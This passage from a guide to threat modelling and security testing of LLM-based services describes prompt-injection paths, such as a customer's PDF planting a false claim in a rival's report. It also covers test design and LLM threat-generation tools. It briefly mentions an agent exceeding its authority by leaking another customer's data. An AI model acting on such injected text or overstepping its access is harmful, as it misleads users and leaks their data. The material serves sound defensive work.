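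The last path has only one control, so every cut set must include it. The other three paths share two controls, and either one covers all three. The smallest cut set therefore has two controls, for example the second factor and the one-customer query.

A team that dealt with each entry point in turn would need four controls: fixed fields at P1, fixed fields at P2, limits on the form, and the second factor. Removing any one of them would reopen a path. So a team can't conclude that it has found the smallest set of controls just because it needs every control in the set.

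A team can check the 63 possible combinations of six controls by hand, but will want software for 20 controls, which have more than a million. A quick method is to start with each control that is the only one that stops a particular path, then keep adding whichever control stops the most remaining paths. This usually gives a good set of controls, though not always the smallest.

The smallest set of controls may also be the wrong one. The one-customer query stops three paths, but it also removes the market background from every report, since P4 can no longer use other customers' records. The analyst's check keeps the background but takes time for every report, and it stops the paths only if she catches the false claims.

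Changing the architecture may avoid this choice. The company could keep market background in a separate store that only its own analysts can write to, and let P4 read that store together with B's own records. This would remove the three paths from A's text to B's report, because no component would connect the two. It would also remove a path from a customer feedback form, which the company might add next year, provided the form feeds the customer store. Fixed fields at P1 would not remove that path. However, the company would have to pay analysts to write the background, and the separate store wouldn't help if P3 could search the web.

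Aviv and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in one of their single-threat demonstrations. A payments platform runs one credential provider for all its merchants, and a small merchant uses it to target the payment credentials of a rival's customers. The researchers class this as an architectural failure because the signatures identify the platform but not the merchant whose data influenced the result. Better signatures on the same shared component would still leave the merchants' data mixed together.

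### Comparing sets of controls on a healthcare assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026) uses attack–defence trees to compare sets of controls for its healthcare assistant. In each attack path, the attacker first gains a foothold, such as a doctor's stolen login, and then carries out the attack, such as sending the model a malicious prompt.

The researchers gave every step an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating software flaws:

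E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors describe how close the attacker has to be (AV), how complicated the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a legitimate user has to do something (UI). Higher scores mean easier attacks. When the attacker can choose between footholds, the group of footholds gets the score of the easiest one. A path is assumed to be as hard as its hardest part, so it gets the lower of its foothold and attack scores.

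An attacker can gain a foothold for prompt injection in five ways: taking over a user's account, taking over the user's computer, being a malicious user, stealing a key, or intercepting the connection. The attack path's starting value is 3.89, the formula's maximum.

| Controls added | Score for foothold | Score for attack | Score for path | Cost level (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
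| On one foothold (the user's computer) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| On all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| On the attack only (cleaning and separating prompt text) | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| On all footholds, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

The second row shows why blocking only one route often helps less than expected. Device controls lower the score for taking over a computer to 1.62, but an attacker can take over the account instead, which scores 2.84. Guarding the attack itself lowers the path's score further and may cost less. The best place for controls also differs between paths. On a second path, where the attacker interferes with the software that hands out tasks, guarding the attack alone gives the same 1.62 as putting controls on every foothold.

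These numbers rank design options and don't measure how the assistant would behave under attack. The researchers took the scores from published flaws in other software that seemed comparable, and decided themselves how much each control would change a factor. By the control table's definitions, every control here is at best "claimed". The researchers also left logging and alerts out of the score, reasoning that these limit the damage without making the attack harder, so a team that ranked controls by this score alone would never choose them.

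The tree also seems to lack a path for an outsider who can write to a reference source that the assistant consults. It requires one of the five footholds before any prompt injection, even one through such a source. But this outsider doesn't need a doctor's login or computer, just as the stranger in EchoLeak needed only to send an e-mail. Controls on all five footholds would leave this path open, and the score of 1.62 doesn't reflect it.

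### When two controls miss the same attacks

In the last row of the healthcare table, human approval for risky actions adds nothing to the path's score. That follows from scoring a path by its hardest part, which gives no credit for a second obstacle of equal or lesser difficulty. Many people make the opposite assumption and multiply the failure rates of the two controls, which gives full credit for both. The right answer usually lies in between:

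P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose the company has two filters for attachments, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first lets 100 through. If the second filter's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1 percent of attacks get past both. But if attacks that get past the first filter are also harder for the second to catch, it might miss 60 of the 100, so 6 percent get past both. The second filter's data sheet would be the same in both cases, because it still misses only 10 percent of all attacks if it does better on those the first one catches.

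A tester can tell the two cases apart by running the second filter on the attacks that the first one missed. This takes more than a hundred attacks, because a hundred would yield only about ten misses from the first filter, too few to tell whether the second filter misses 10 percent of them or 30 percent.

Controls that depend on the same model's judgement probably fail together often. Suppose the company uses a model at step 1 to check a PDF for doubtful claims, then uses the same model at step 5 to check the finished report. If the model rates a claim that a rival's pumps break down as plausible at step 1, it will probably do so again at step 5. The second check may be weaker, because the claim is now in the service's own words and sits among genuine findings. Using a model from a different company for one of the checks may help, but two models trained on much the same text could make the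 same mistakes about pumps.

People can also fail in the same way as a model. In the $80 camera purchase, the user approved the higher limit partly because the sub-agent had raised no objection, and both had seen the merchant's explanation. The security requirements that Aviv and colleagues list for the payment protocol include each party carrying out its own checks and not relying solely on another's word.

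The analyst at step 5 is a separate control only if she works from separate evidence. If she compares the report with P4's prepared material, she will find the false claim in both and pass it, whereas looking for the original research would show her there isn't any. The one-customer query is more independent than either model check because it excludes A's text no matter how plausible it is.

### Turning steps into tests

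Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out whether its weaknesses can be exploited. Traditionally, they have reported that they gained access, for example by obtaining a password or reading a protected file. The pump maker never gains such access. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) proposes that a test should instead count as successful when the tester makes the AI behave in a way that defeats a stated purpose of the system, using only what the assumed attacker could do.

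The procedure has six steps. The testers write down the objectives the system must preserve, list the AI behaviour that affects each objective, and find the places where an attacker could influence that behaviour. They then define what counts as failure, run the attack scenarios and report the evidence. A team that has already walked its scenarios through the system has done much of the first three steps.

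An objective has to be as specific as the harm in a scenario. For the report service, that means writing "No report contains a factual claim about a company that our own research doesn't support" rather than "Reports should be reliable."

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define failure before the test so that testers can't decide afterwards that whatever happened was serious. In their example, an assistant helps a security team sort alerts, and an attacker plants text in a web page or log entry that the assistant will read. Failure could mean that the assistant recommends closing a serious case or leaves key evidence out of its summary, but not that the summary is awkwardly worded. The example shows how to plan such a test and doesn't include results from a real assistant.

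For the pump maker's scenario, the tester can use a copy of the service with invented customers. The false claim should be about an invented pump with an unusual name, so that the tester can easily find the claim even if a model rewords the rest of it.

| Test | Starting state | What the tester does | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | A has a registered address | Sends the PDF as A | P1's description contains the claim |
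| Step 4 | The claim is already in A's stored records | Requests a report for B | P4's material for B contains the claim |
| Step 5 | The claim is already in the material for B | Sends the report through normal review | The analyst passes it |
| Whole path | The store is empty | Sends the PDF as A, then requests B's report | B's report contains the claim |

Testing the steps separately matters because chance variation in a model's output can hide a weakness. If P1 happens to omit the claim from its description, a test of the whole path appears to pass, and nobody learns that P4 mixes customers' records. Putting the claim directly into the store tests P4 whatever P1 does. The whole-path test is still necessary because the claim may change along the way in a way that makes a later step fail. At step 5, the analyst shouldn't know which report contains the planted claim, or she will read it more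 carefully than usual.

The tester also needs to run the same requests without the PDF as a baseline. If P3 sometimes produces false complaints about pumps even without the PDF, a complaint in B's report doesn't prove that A's attack worked.

### How many trials

A tester can get strong evidence that a database query returns only B's records by reading the query and testing a few unusual cases. A model's responses vary, so the tester has to repeat each attack on the model and report the number of trials.

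A single success shows that the path is open. Showing that it is closed takes much more work. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, no successes in 100 trials gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent on the true success rate. If the rate were higher, 100 straight failures would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Ten trials with no successes give a bound of about 26 percent by the exact formula, which offers little reassurance. A bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

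Three percent may still be too high. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of working and A sends 50 PDFs over a year, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that even a rare failure may be unacceptable if the system has a lot of authority.

The bound applies only to the attacks that the tester tried. A hundred trials of one PDF show how the service handles that PDF, but the pump maker can write a different one. Testing ten versions of the claim ten times each is usually more informative, but the result is an average over those ten versions. An attacker keeps trying versions until one works and then reuses it, so the success rate of the most successful version matters more than the average.

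The trials also have to be independent. P1's description stays in the store after each run, so a claim from the third trial could appear in the report from the eighth. The tester should reset the copy of the service between trials and record the model and prompt versions, the stored data and the tools' permissions. If some attempts succeed, the tester should report a range as well as a rate. Four successes in 100 trials, for example, are compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 10 percent.

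### Sorting the results

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes. Applied to the report service, they might look like this:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | B's report repeatedly contains A's claim |
| Conditional penetration | It does so only when B has few records of its own |
| Behavioural susceptibility | P1 repeats the claim, but the claim never reaches B |
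| Non-security model failure | P3 invents a complaint about a pump with no PDF involved |
| No penetration observed | None of the trials put the claim in a report |

The third outcome matters because P1's repetition of the claim, though harmless today, meets the precondition for later steps. A change to P4 could complete the path.

The fourth needs more care than its name suggests, because the proposal reserves "penetration" for failures that an adversary causes. An agent that exceeds its authority unprompted could therefore be classed under the fourth and passed to the team that looks after the model's quality. If P3 fills a gap in B's report with another customer's figures, the report discloses confidential data whether or not anybody attacked. A security team should keep such results and test the same controls against them.

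The proposal also advises against findings such as "the model was fooled", because they don't identify what to repair. A usable finding would be "A registered customer put a false claim into another customer's report in 14 of 100 trials, because P4 reads text from all customers and ignores the source label." The company can then change P4 and repeat the 100 trials.

### Static checks, comparisons and attacks

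Some of these tests can run automatically. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for the payment protocol that identifies the type of deployment and then selects the threats that apply. It runs static checks, which examine one component's code or settings, cross-role checks, which look for inconsistencies between parties, and adversarial checks, which send hostile input and observe the result.

The report service shows why a team might want all three. The team can read P4's query to see which records it fetches. It has to compare what P1 writes with what P4 reads to see that both use the same store, because neither component's settings would show this alone. To find out whether P1 repeats the claim, the team has to send the PDF.

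The researchers evaluated the scanner on the testbed they had built for their own attacks, and included a layer-ablation study, which removes one kind of check at a time to find out what each contributes. Such a testbed can show that a scanner finds the problems its makers had in mind, but not how many other problems someone else's deployment would contain or how many false alarms the scanner would raise there. A team can apply the ablation idea with little effort by recording which kind of check found each problem. If tests with hostile PDFs keep revealing faults that a comparison of components could have caught earlier, the team should do more comparisons before starting the slower tests.

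Automated tests are most useful after the system changes. If the team adds a tool, rewords a prompt or switches to a new model, earlier results may no longer show that a control works, only that it is present. The team should then lower the control's mark in the table and repeat the tests for every path that relied on it.

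## Using language models to propose threats and scenarios

An automated test repeats an attack that somebody has already thought of. Several teams have also tried to automate the earlier step of thinking of attacks, by giving a language model a description of a system and asking it to list what could go wrong. This is fast. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) say in *Auspex* that their tool at the bank JP Morgan Chase produces in minutes what takes weeks or months by hand. It is harder to establish how many of the listed threats are real and how many real threats are missing.

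### From a description to a table

Most of these tools have the same basic design. The user supplies a diagram or a written description of the system. The software puts it into a prompt with a framework such as STRIDE and formatting instructions. The model then returns a table with one threat in each row, usually with a category and often with a suggested control. Some tools also retrieve material such as old threat models or reports of recent attacks and add it to the prompt.

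Auspex works in two stages. In the first, a model turns an architecture diagram into a long description, a shorter one, a list of key features and a list of components the analysis must include. In the second, the user picks a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst, and the model lists threats, then categorises each one in response to further prompts. The prompts, which the bank has not published in full, incorporate the working habits of its own threat modellers. Users can correct the text from each stage, and they should, because the second stage is unlikely to cover a component that the first left out.

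ThreMoLIA, a Swedish tool, is meant for applications that contain a language model. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) planned for it to retrieve design documents and earlier threat models and finish with a quality check. They warn that important details can get lost if the tool retrieves too much.

AegisShield, by Grofsky (2025), adds current data from the US National Vulnerability Database and from an exchange where organisations share reports of attacks. A reviewer can use this data to spot a known flaw in a library, but can't learn from it that the report service's P4 mixes different customers' records, because that fact is only in the company's own code. A tool that retrieves reports from a public exchange also reads text that strangers wrote, so prompt injection is a threat to the tool itself.

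### Filling in a framework or searching for a path

These tools mainly fill in a framework. Auspex calls its rows "threat scenarios", but each row describes one threat and lists its categories, without recording what the attacker gains at each step. A reader could therefore miss a multi-step attack even if every step had its own row.

Searching for a path also means checking that something supplies each step's precondition. A model can write the pump maker's attack as a fluent story in seconds, but the story may rely on the workflow saving P1's description where P4 will read it, which nobody had confirmed. A reviewer who wants a path should ask the model to fill in the columns of the earlier scenario table and mark every precondition that the system description doesn't support.

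### STRIDE-GPT and the 48 payment threats

The most carefully documented comparison from 2026 uses the catalogue of threats to Google's payment protocol that Aviv and colleagues had built with MAESTRO. To see how much of the catalogue a different method would find, they chose STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool in which a language model applies STRIDE to a system description.

They ran the tool once for each of the five architectures, using the model gpt-5.3, and changed only the architecture description in the input. The input left out anything that might give away the answers, such as MAESTRO's terms, the catalogue's titles and the expected number of threats. The five runs produced 124 rows.

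A second model, gpt-5.5, compared each of the 48 catalogue threats with all the rows. For a full match, the rows had to cover the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and any relevant architectural conditions. A partial match covered the failure and its effect but missed or generalised some protocol detail. The researchers checked every proposed match by hand and changed one from full to partial.

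| Family of threats | Full match | Partial match | Not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| State binding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT fully or partly identified two thirds of the threats in the catalogue. It did best on authority spoofing and worst on accountability, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. All 124 rows matched something in the catalogue, so the tool added no new threats.

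The figure of two thirds could be too high or too low. STRIDE-GPT and the catalogue used the same definitions of the protocol's phases and security properties, which may have raised the agreement. But the researchers checked only the matches against the rows, not the 16 misses. If gpt-5.5 overlooked a relevant row, the tool found more than the table shows. Two outside annotators examined the 16 misses, but they were deciding whether each was a valid threat that no matched entry already covered. They agreed on 15 and settled on the same answer for the last.

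One run per architecture also isn't enough to measure how much the results vary. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this variation could matter, because the model that performs the cross-role checks in the researchers' scanner detected two of the threats on the testbed in only three of five runs.

The absence of new threats is weaker evidence for the catalogue than it seems, because a row counted as known if it supported any of the 48 entries, and a broad row about tampering with messages between agents would probably match at least one. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats and got a different result. The models produced some plausible threats that weren't among the known ones, though their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

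Finally, Aviv and colleagues compared one framework with another, so their result doesn't show whether a model that traced attack scenarios would have found the 16 missing threats or different ones.

### How the developers tested the other tools

Crossman and colleagues tested Auspex on eight real banking systems, using GPT-4-Turbo. For each system, an expert who had already analysed it by hand judged the tool's output. The experts called 85 of the 246 proposed threats false positives, so the precision was 0.65. The researchers could not measure recall, which would have shown how much Auspex missed, because the experts' own analyses were not standardised enough to serve as a reference list.

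The experts also agreed that 16 of the 85 false positives were realistic. A threat can be realistic for banks in general but impossible in one particular system. If that is what the experts meant, these 16 are the hardest false positives for an outsider to reject. The experts could also correct the STRIDE categories, but changed none for seven of the eight systems. Crossman and colleagues take this to mean that the experts saw no need for changes, but the experts may not have looked closely at 30 or so labels.

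Grofsky compared over 8,000 threats generated by AegisShield with 243 that experts had written in 15 case studies. AegisShield's descriptions were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and the tool could link 85.4 percent of its threats to a technique in ATT&CK. These results don't show that the threats were real. "P4 reads one customer's records" and "P4 reads every customer's records" would score as very similar texts, but only the second describes a problem. AegisShield also generated more than 30 threats for each one the experts wrote, so it is unsurprising that many resembled an expert's.

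ThreMoLIA has had the most informative test, because its developers tried it on systems with known faults. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE without a language model. The comparison used two applications that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable for training: AzureGoat, a cloud service, and VulnBank, a bank with an AI customer support feature.

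| Tool and input | AzureGoat (7 vulnerabilities) | VulnBank (63 vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, some extra documentation | – | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | – | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | – | 58 |

Adamov and colleagues report that ThreMoLIA's merged result covered 65 of 70 vulnerabilities, against 39 for Microsoft's tool. Without the extra documentation or the merging, ThreMoLIA still covered 53. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the AI feature, as one would expect from its age and purpose, but that explains only part of the gap. On the 53 ordinary vulnerabilities in VulnBank, the merged ThreMoLIA result covered 48 and Microsoft's tool covered 35.

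These figures are a kind of recall, and the researchers did not count false positives. A vulnerability counted as covered if an expert thought at least one proposed threat described it or the condition behind it. A tool that listed every conceivable threat at every component could therefore score 100 percent. GPT-5 may also have learned about both applications in training, since they are public. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise the designs. The researchers were also testing their own tool.

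ThreMoLIA missed nine of VulnBank's vulnerabilities when given some extra documentation. When given more, it found 83 percent of the full set. If the misses in the two runs had been unrelated, the second run should have found about seven of the nine, but the merged result shows that it found four. A second run is therefore useful, but runs with the same model tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, so agreement between them is weak evidence that none remain.

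### Asking a model whether a threat is real

If a third of the rows may be false, someone has to sort them, perhaps with a model's help. Mbaka and Tuma tested this kind of help in the pilot for their experiment on judging prepared lists of threats. In the pilot, 41 students each judged ten real and ten bogus threats, spread over two systems. Some students had a data flow diagram, some consulted GPT-3.5 Turbo, some had both, and some had neither.

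| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The students who consulted the model all took its first advice, and they accepted more threats of both kinds. Those with only the model judged about 14.7 of the 20 threats correctly on average, barely more than the 14.3 for students with no help. Those with both the diagram and the model averaged 10.7, close to guessing.

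The groups had only about ten students each, most of them knew little about security, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. A current model would probably give better advice. But the tendency to accept the first answer comes from the reader, and it may be harder to resist when the answers are usually right. Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners, but no results appear to be public.

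*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 98 students in two countries judged a similar mixture of real and fabricated threats. Students found data flow diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between components in order. But when they had both diagrams, the data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they judged the threats. Reviewers still need a diagram to find threats, but it may help less with rejecting them, because what rules out a threat is often a setting or permission that the diagram doesn't show.

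### Checking paths by running them

Some systems carry out the attack instead of relying on anyone's opinion. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Singapore Armed Forces use to prepare defence exercises. The system has full access to a closed practice network. It lists the software on each machine, looks for known weaknesses and tries each one separately. It then searches for a sequence of working attacks that leads to a chosen goal, carrying out the steps as it goes. For each attack, it records the access an attacker needs beforehand and the access they gain if it succeeds, much like the precondition and gain columns in a scenario table.

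When AEGIS tests a single weakness, the model has to leave a file on the target machine. Ordinary software then checks that the file is there, so AEGIS doesn't rely on the model's own report of success. Tung and colleagues introduced these separate trials partly because an existing model-based tool had looked at a version number and ruled out an attack without trying it.

On a network of 46 machines, trainees rated the resulting paths as comparable to human-written ones, for example in how believable and challenging they were. Those ratings measure the quality of an exercise, not whether the system found every path. AEGIS also deals with ordinary computers, where each step gains control of a machine or an account. AEGIS in this form couldn't represent the pump maker's attack, because the pump maker never gains such control.

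### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using a model to widen the search and leaving the verdicts to people and tests. A team could divide the work like this:

| Task | What to delegate to a model | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system | Draft the list of components and flows from the documents | Compare it with the running system, and add who can write each part of every prompt |
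| Filling in a framework | Answer every cell, in at least two passes | Merge duplicates, and have someone look for omissions without using the model's list |
| Writing scenarios | Suggest next steps and other routes to the same harm | Confirm each precondition |
| Judging a threat | Name the fact that would make it impossible, and where to find that fact | Look at the code, setting or data |
| Preparing tests | Draft inputs and expected results | Define failure, and run the test on a copy of the system |

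The second pass will probably add more if it uses a different model or different documents, though none of these studies tested that directly. Before using an outside provider, the team should decide whether it may send that provider a description of the system's weak points.

Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest three requirements for a useful entry. It should identify the design flaw and propose a remedy, argue why the threat matters, and fit the system under review. The reviewer can check the last requirement first because the check is quick. If the entry reads equally well with "P1" replaced by the name of any other process, it isn't specific enough to P1. The reviewer should then ask the model once for the missing details and drop the entry if the second answer is no more specific.

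Rows that pass this filter may still describe something the architecture prevents. Suppose a model proposes that a customer hides an instruction in a PDF, and P1 follows it and sends other customers' records to an outside server. For this attack to work, P1 must read the PDF, follow the instruction, have access to other customers' records and be able to connect to the internet. The reviewer lists these conditions and looks for a fact that contradicts one of them. If P1's network settings block all outside connections and somebody has tested them, the attack fails as written.

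Rejecting a threat requires evidence as good as the evidence that a control is in place. For example, the threat to a code repository that Mbaka and Tuma label bogus is bogus only if the owner has switched on GitHub's protection rules. A reviewer who knows only that GitHub offers these rules should leave the threat open until somebody has checked that they are on.

A rejected row can also contain a step that works. Blocking P1's connections stops it from sending records to a server, but P1 might still follow the hidden instruction and change what it passes to the rest of the service. The reviewer should cross out only the part that the network settings prevent, and keep "P1 follows instructions in a PDF" as a possible first step for other scenarios.

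## Errors of judgement and deciding when to stop

People have to decide which threats are likely and when to stop looking, whether a person or a language model proposes the threats. Psychologists have studied such judgements in experiments, mostly with students and everyday questions. Their results suggest that lists and scenarios mislead people in different ways, and that people seldom notice.

### Missing branches

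*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when part of a list is missing. Participants saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a heading for all other problems. Some participants saw a version with three branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

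Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The table's figures come from *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a later account by the same three researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
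| 16 professional mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave "other" about a third of the share it should have had, and the mechanics about half, although the instructions warned that the headings probably didn't cover everything. In a second study, people with a shortened diagram also thought starting failures were less likely overall. A short list may therefore make a system look safer.

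The "should have been" column comes from the answers of people who saw the full diagram, so the experiment shows that the layout changes people's estimates, but it doesn't show which estimates were closer to the truth. Some participants may also have put a missing cause under a heading that remained, for example by blaming the battery for a bad starter motor. Nobody asked the participants to search for missing causes, but a reviewer with a whole day could do so.

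Still, the result suggests that people will probably give too little weight to the "everything else" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios. None of the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried on the report service identified excessive agency, and a team using any of them would have had a full table with no sign that a threat was missing.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. A team with ten headings for the language model and one for "ordinary software" may therefore overestimate how much of the risk comes from the model.

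Experts overlook some causes of failure because those causes involve connections between parts. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables for several safety systems ran too close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An inspector using a checklist with one line for each cooling system could have ticked all five lines correctly and still missed the risk they shared.

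One sign of this problem is that every finding in a finished review carries a label from the list. Each reviewer can guard against it by writing down a few worries before opening the list. It may also help to imagine that a harm has already happened and explain how ("It is next March, and B has just complained about a false report. How did it get there?"). The team then checks whether the list has a place for each answer.

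### Ticks without evidence

A checklist can also include the right question and still mislead if somebody ticked it without looking. The record often contains signs of this, such as the same sentence in thirty evidence cells, a check older than the latest change to the component, or no "don't know" among the answers to the 166 STRIDE questions.

An auditor can choose 20 of the 166 answers at random and repeat the checks. If all 20 hold up, the formula used earlier for repeated attacks gives an upper bound of about 14 percent on the share of wrong answers, so roughly 20 of the 166 could still be wrong. The choice has to be random because answers that look doubtful, or that the team is proud of, are poor evidence about the rest. The lead reviewer can also slip in a question about a control that the service doesn't have and see whether anyone ticks it.

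### Memorable attacks and favourite attacks

People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily remember or imagine an example. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, found that this distorted people's estimates of how often different causes kill. Participants couldn't correct for the sources of bias even when told to avoid them. According to Slovic and colleagues, participants in this research thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, but strokes killed about 11 times as many.

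News coverage may be part of the reason. Two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People tended to overestimate the kinds of death that the papers reported, but Slovic and colleagues note that readers' concerns could also influence the coverage, since editors print what readers already care about.

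Security teams read about attacks in much the same way. Articles and conference talks cover attack chains such as EchoLeak, but a database that any account can open is only logged in a task tracker. This may help explain why practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk when it ranked much lower in incident records, though those records also have gaps.

Writing a scenario can have the same effect as reading about one. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. After spending 40 minutes on the pump maker, a team will find him easy to imagine, so it should avoid estimating his chances at the end of that session. Past incidents can also limit what people imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite a study of flood plains in which managers treated the size of recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry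 about.

Experts can also rely too heavily on the kind of attack they know best. Someone who has spent years on malicious attachments may write nine scenarios, seven of which start with an attachment. To spot this, the team can list only the attacker, entry point and harm of each scenario. If most of the scenarios share two of the three, they are variants of a few scenarios. Someone else should then choose the next entry point, and the expert can help work out the steps of the attack.

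### Details that make a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination, to 142 students. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, but 85 percent chose it. Expertise didn't protect physicians from a similar error. On average, 91 percent ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

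Their forecasting experiments are closer to security work. One group estimated the chance of an event, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a stated cause. The figures are geometric means.

| Participants | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
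| 115 people at a forecasting congress | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |

Most people in the second group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They rated the more detailed story more than three times as likely.

The causal link seems to matter a lot. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29 percent made the error. This is a problem for security reviewers, because a good attack scenario is a series of causal links.

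The pump maker's scenario depends on four unchecked assumptions. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the probability that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Adding that the pump maker wants to win a contract before a trade fair makes the story better but can only lower its probability. Confirmed details don't lower it, because they add no uncertainty.

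A tester still needs a specific scenario, so the team should keep the details and use them to plan the test. It should estimate the likelihood of the harm separately, counting every route to it, because the probability of one detailed scenario is only a lower bound on the probability of that harm.

Scenarios also draw attention away from harms with many unlikely causes. An attack with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working once the previous ones have, succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 4 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by scenarios will favour the single story of likely steps. They consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

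Rewording the question can reduce the error. When students estimated percentages in a health survey, 65 percent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 percent made this error. The rate fell to 11 percent when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A review team could ask, "Out of 100 services like this one, how many would send a customer a false claim this year? In how many would the claim come from another customer's PDF?" The answers will still be guesses, but the second is less likely to exceed the first.

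Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. Other psychologists have argued that some participants took "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The participants also judged somebody else's stories and couldn't check any of the details, whereas a security team can look at the query or send the PDF.

### Feeling finished

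A team's confidence is also a poor guide to whether it has found enough threats. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to 1, they were right 90 percent of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

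None of these people was reviewing a computer system, but the students who applied STRIDE to the newspaper system also had little idea how much they had missed. A team needs some evidence about undiscovered threats that doesn't depend on how thorough its members think they have been.

### Estimating what nobody found

The *capture-recapture* method comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and counts how many are marked. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population. The same method can be used with two separate searches for threats.

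Suppose one search finds n₁ real threats, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same. If the second search is equally likely to find a threat whether or not the first one did, it should find the same share of the first search's threats as of all N threats:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search finds 30 threats, the other finds 20, and 12 are found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the two searches found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different threats, which leaves about 12 that nobody has found.

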